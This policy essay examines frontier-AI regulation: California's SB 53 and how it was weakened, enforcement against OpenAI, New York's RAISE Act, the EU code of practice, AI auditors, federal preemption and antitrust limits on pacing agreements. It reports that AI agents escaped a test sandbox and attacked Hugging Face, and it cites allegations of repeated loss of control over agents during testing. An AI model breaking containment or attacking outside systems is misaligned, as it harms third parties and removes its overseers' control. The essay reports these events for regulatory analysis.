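Two clauses in SB 53 let other arrangements replace parts of it. Under the first, the state can accept a federal standard for incident reporting instead of its own, even one that appears only in a guidance document. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then ignores it breaks California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on developers that choose it. Under the second, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The Department of Defense and a developer could therefore agree on terms that override part of the law, and the public would have no say in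 them.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

### How the bill became weaker

Legislators also bargain over bills. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature. Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill Newsom would sign (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

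According to a late analysis by the California Legislature, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took assessments of internal use out of public view. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

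The whistleblower rules now cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) strongly criticizes this limit. But California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, and the new rules give strong protection to those they cover. Once a covered employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

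### An attack that nobody had to report

California's AI safety law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

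Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The law excludes safety evaluations for only one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its own developer, though KQED describes the exclusion without that limit.

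Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A statute can therefore miss the first important incident, just as a voluntary commitment can, but SB 53 did at least give officials a text to amend.

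### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Fortune reported the first accusation, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. A later accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that there were no tiers in the company's reports on its next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

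OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that document does not cover loss of control, one of the four categories. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally, it kept its promise to assess the models but may still have broken the duty to publish summaries. Either way, an outsider could spot the problem by comparing two public documents.

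The Midas Project cannot sue, so the decision whether to sue lies with Attorney General Rob Bonta. At the end of September his office subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states had already demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Duball mentions reports of a federal inquiry into several developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

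California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations.

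The older laws may suit this case better. SB 53's remedy when a company breaks its framework is a modest fine, whereas Bonta is asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. If he wins on the claim that OpenAI misled people, companies will have to take more care with every safety promise they publish, including voluntary ones, and some may respond by promising less. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

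### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She said the original lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring the act close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and keep to it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

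| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Those whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
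| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

New York's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, so the act could become stricter without another vote. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires major frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

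*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. A law like SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials the means to check them. The report acknowledges that California still has to improve its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports the second point.

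### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), does not itself repeal any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC argues no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, and that it has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order.

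Congress can override state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way if it does. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

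The uncertainty also affects bargaining. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company offers more when a law is likely. If developers expect Congress to suspend the state laws and put little in their place, they have less reason to offer anything.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union combines statute and negotiation more deliberately. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It describes the duties briefly and in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details.

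Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others. The Commission published it in July 2025. If the code had failed or proved inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself, which was a much more credible threat than a bill that might never pass.

A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission can take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still comply with the Act, whereas Tesla could stay out of Sweden's collective agreement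 altogether.

Affected parties were consulted on the drafting but could not veto the code, whereas a union dissatisfied with wage talks can refuse to sign and go on strike. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had their own workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access. Early drafts treated large-scale discrimination as one of the main risks, but it is not among the four that the final code requires every signatory to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Organisations of authors and publishers said the copyright provisions failed to protect them.

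The framework that OpenAI published for SB 53 has the same four risk categories as the code. The company apparently wrote one document with both jurisdictions in mind. If so, California's attorney general can now enforce promises whose outline came from negotiations in Brussels.

The code also covers some incidents that SB 53 does not. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. But The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts tests like OpenAI's outside the AI Act.

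Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, so it may soon become clear whether signing the code helps a company under suspicion.

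### Who checks the developers?

Most of these laws depend on someone outside the company who can tell whether it kept its promises. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

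The two laws seem mainly to create a supply of trustworthy auditors. Demand for them has to come from elsewhere, such as the Illinois law or the White House accord. A register would help the public judge whether a company had picked a serious auditor.

Businesses often object that such laws use undefined terms. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that "undefined standards" would make it hard to comply with another of the 2026 bills, on automated decisions at work. The objection is at least as strong for audits of frontier models. AI auditors have few accepted rules like those accountants use to check a company's books, so a developer that follows a weak framework could still pass.

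Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, sees the lack of standards as a reason to involve private verifiers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes regulatory markets, in which private companies compete to develop and deliver methods of regulation. Competition might produce better tests than a government department would. But developers would prefer a verifier that rarely failed them, so competition might also produce lenient tests, and the state would have to supervise the verifiers closely.

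### Proposals for a federal law

Several of the companies now say they want binding rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a slowdown treaty with China. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a more detailed proposal in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

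Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. An article in the magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI systems people already use.

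David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law against smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable, as it was with extended wage agreements, but legislators can exempt small developers, as California largely has. Amodei's waiting period would also hurt the leading companies most, since they would have to stop while others caught up.

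Other objections concern what is known about AI's risks. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Hadfield reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks fears of an existential threat are unfounded and that regulation would needlessly slow innovation. People who agree with him will see little benefit in any of these laws. Even someone who thinks he may be wrong could doubt that Congress would choose the right tests, which is an argument for laws that officials can update quickly.

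### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Developers that agree to restrain each other risk violating competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains how these rules apply to AI.

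Sharing test methods or information about accidents is probably lawful if the companies are careful. A joint pause is much riskier, because competitors who agree to stop developing a product are restricting output, one of the main things the Act was meant to prevent. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first. Felstead thinks even this promise could raise the issue if OpenAI acted on it.

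Competition law can discourage cooperation that a court would have allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. American agencies made the law less clear in December 2024 when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Felstead describes several remedies:

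- Congress could amend a statute on joint research so that it also protects pauses tied to a specific danger. At present that statute excludes agreements that restrict output.
- It could copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from competition law when they share information about cyber threats. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would extend that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
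- The agencies could issue new guidelines.
- Developers could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance.

Only the first of these would give a joint pause firm protection. American unions had a similar problem when courts treated some of their boycotts as illegal restraints of trade, and it took acts of Congress to protect ordinary union activity. The "Mutually Agreed Pacing" that state legislators have asked for would also need legal protection, which a letter from them cannot provide. If a statute ordered the pause, developers would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other. A statute is therefore in some ways the simpler route to slowing down.

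### How much of the Nordic system exists for AI

The table compares the features that make Nordic wage agreements work with what frontier safety frameworks have today. The "By law" column combines US state laws with EU law, so no single jurisdiction has everything listed in it.

| Part of the Nordic system | By promise | By law | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised counterparty (unions) | None | Consultation on the EU code | Anyone with a mandate to bargain for the public |
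| Duty to inform | Voluntary access for reviewers such as METR | Published frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | A right for affected parties to see full test results |
| Monitoring (workplace representatives) | Auditors under the White House accord | Audits in Illinois, Commission evaluations, whistleblower rights | Routine checks by people who bear the risk |
| Court (labour court) | None | Cases that public authorities bring | A right for affected parties to sue over a broken framework |
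| Sanction (damages, strikes) | Bad publicity | Fines, and market restrictions in the EU | A clear power in the state laws to stop a release |
| Reach over outsiders (substitute agreements, sympathy action, extension) | None | Duties on every developer above a size threshold | Smaller developers, and models people have already downloaded |

Legislators have made the most progress on information and the least on establishing a counterparty to negotiate with developers. Without one, an affected party that dislikes a company's safety framework can only complain to an official.

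Affected parties that are organised have sometimes preferred legislation to bargaining. California's union federation sponsored the 2026 bill that stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Newsom signed it with three other bills on workplace AI and surveillance that the federation had welcomed (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). These laws protect workers across the state, including those with no union, whereas Politico's journalists won protection at only one company. But the federation had the members and political weight to get the bills passed, which potential victims of an engineered epidemic lack.

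Legislators could also let affected parties sue. Another California law of 2026 lets children harmed by companion chatbots, or their parents, sue the operator. For a similar right to work against a developer that skipped a test, people would have to be able to ask a court to order the test rather than award damages.

To reach outsiders, Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained a model, how they tested it and what they know about its risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. A foreign developer that refused to register would lose its business customers in the country, and the government could stop businesses from buying a dangerous model by suspending its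 registration.

This would work somewhat like the Swedish unions' blockade of Tesla, except that the law would require customers to take part. That should make it harder to evade, at least for a company that sells access to its models.
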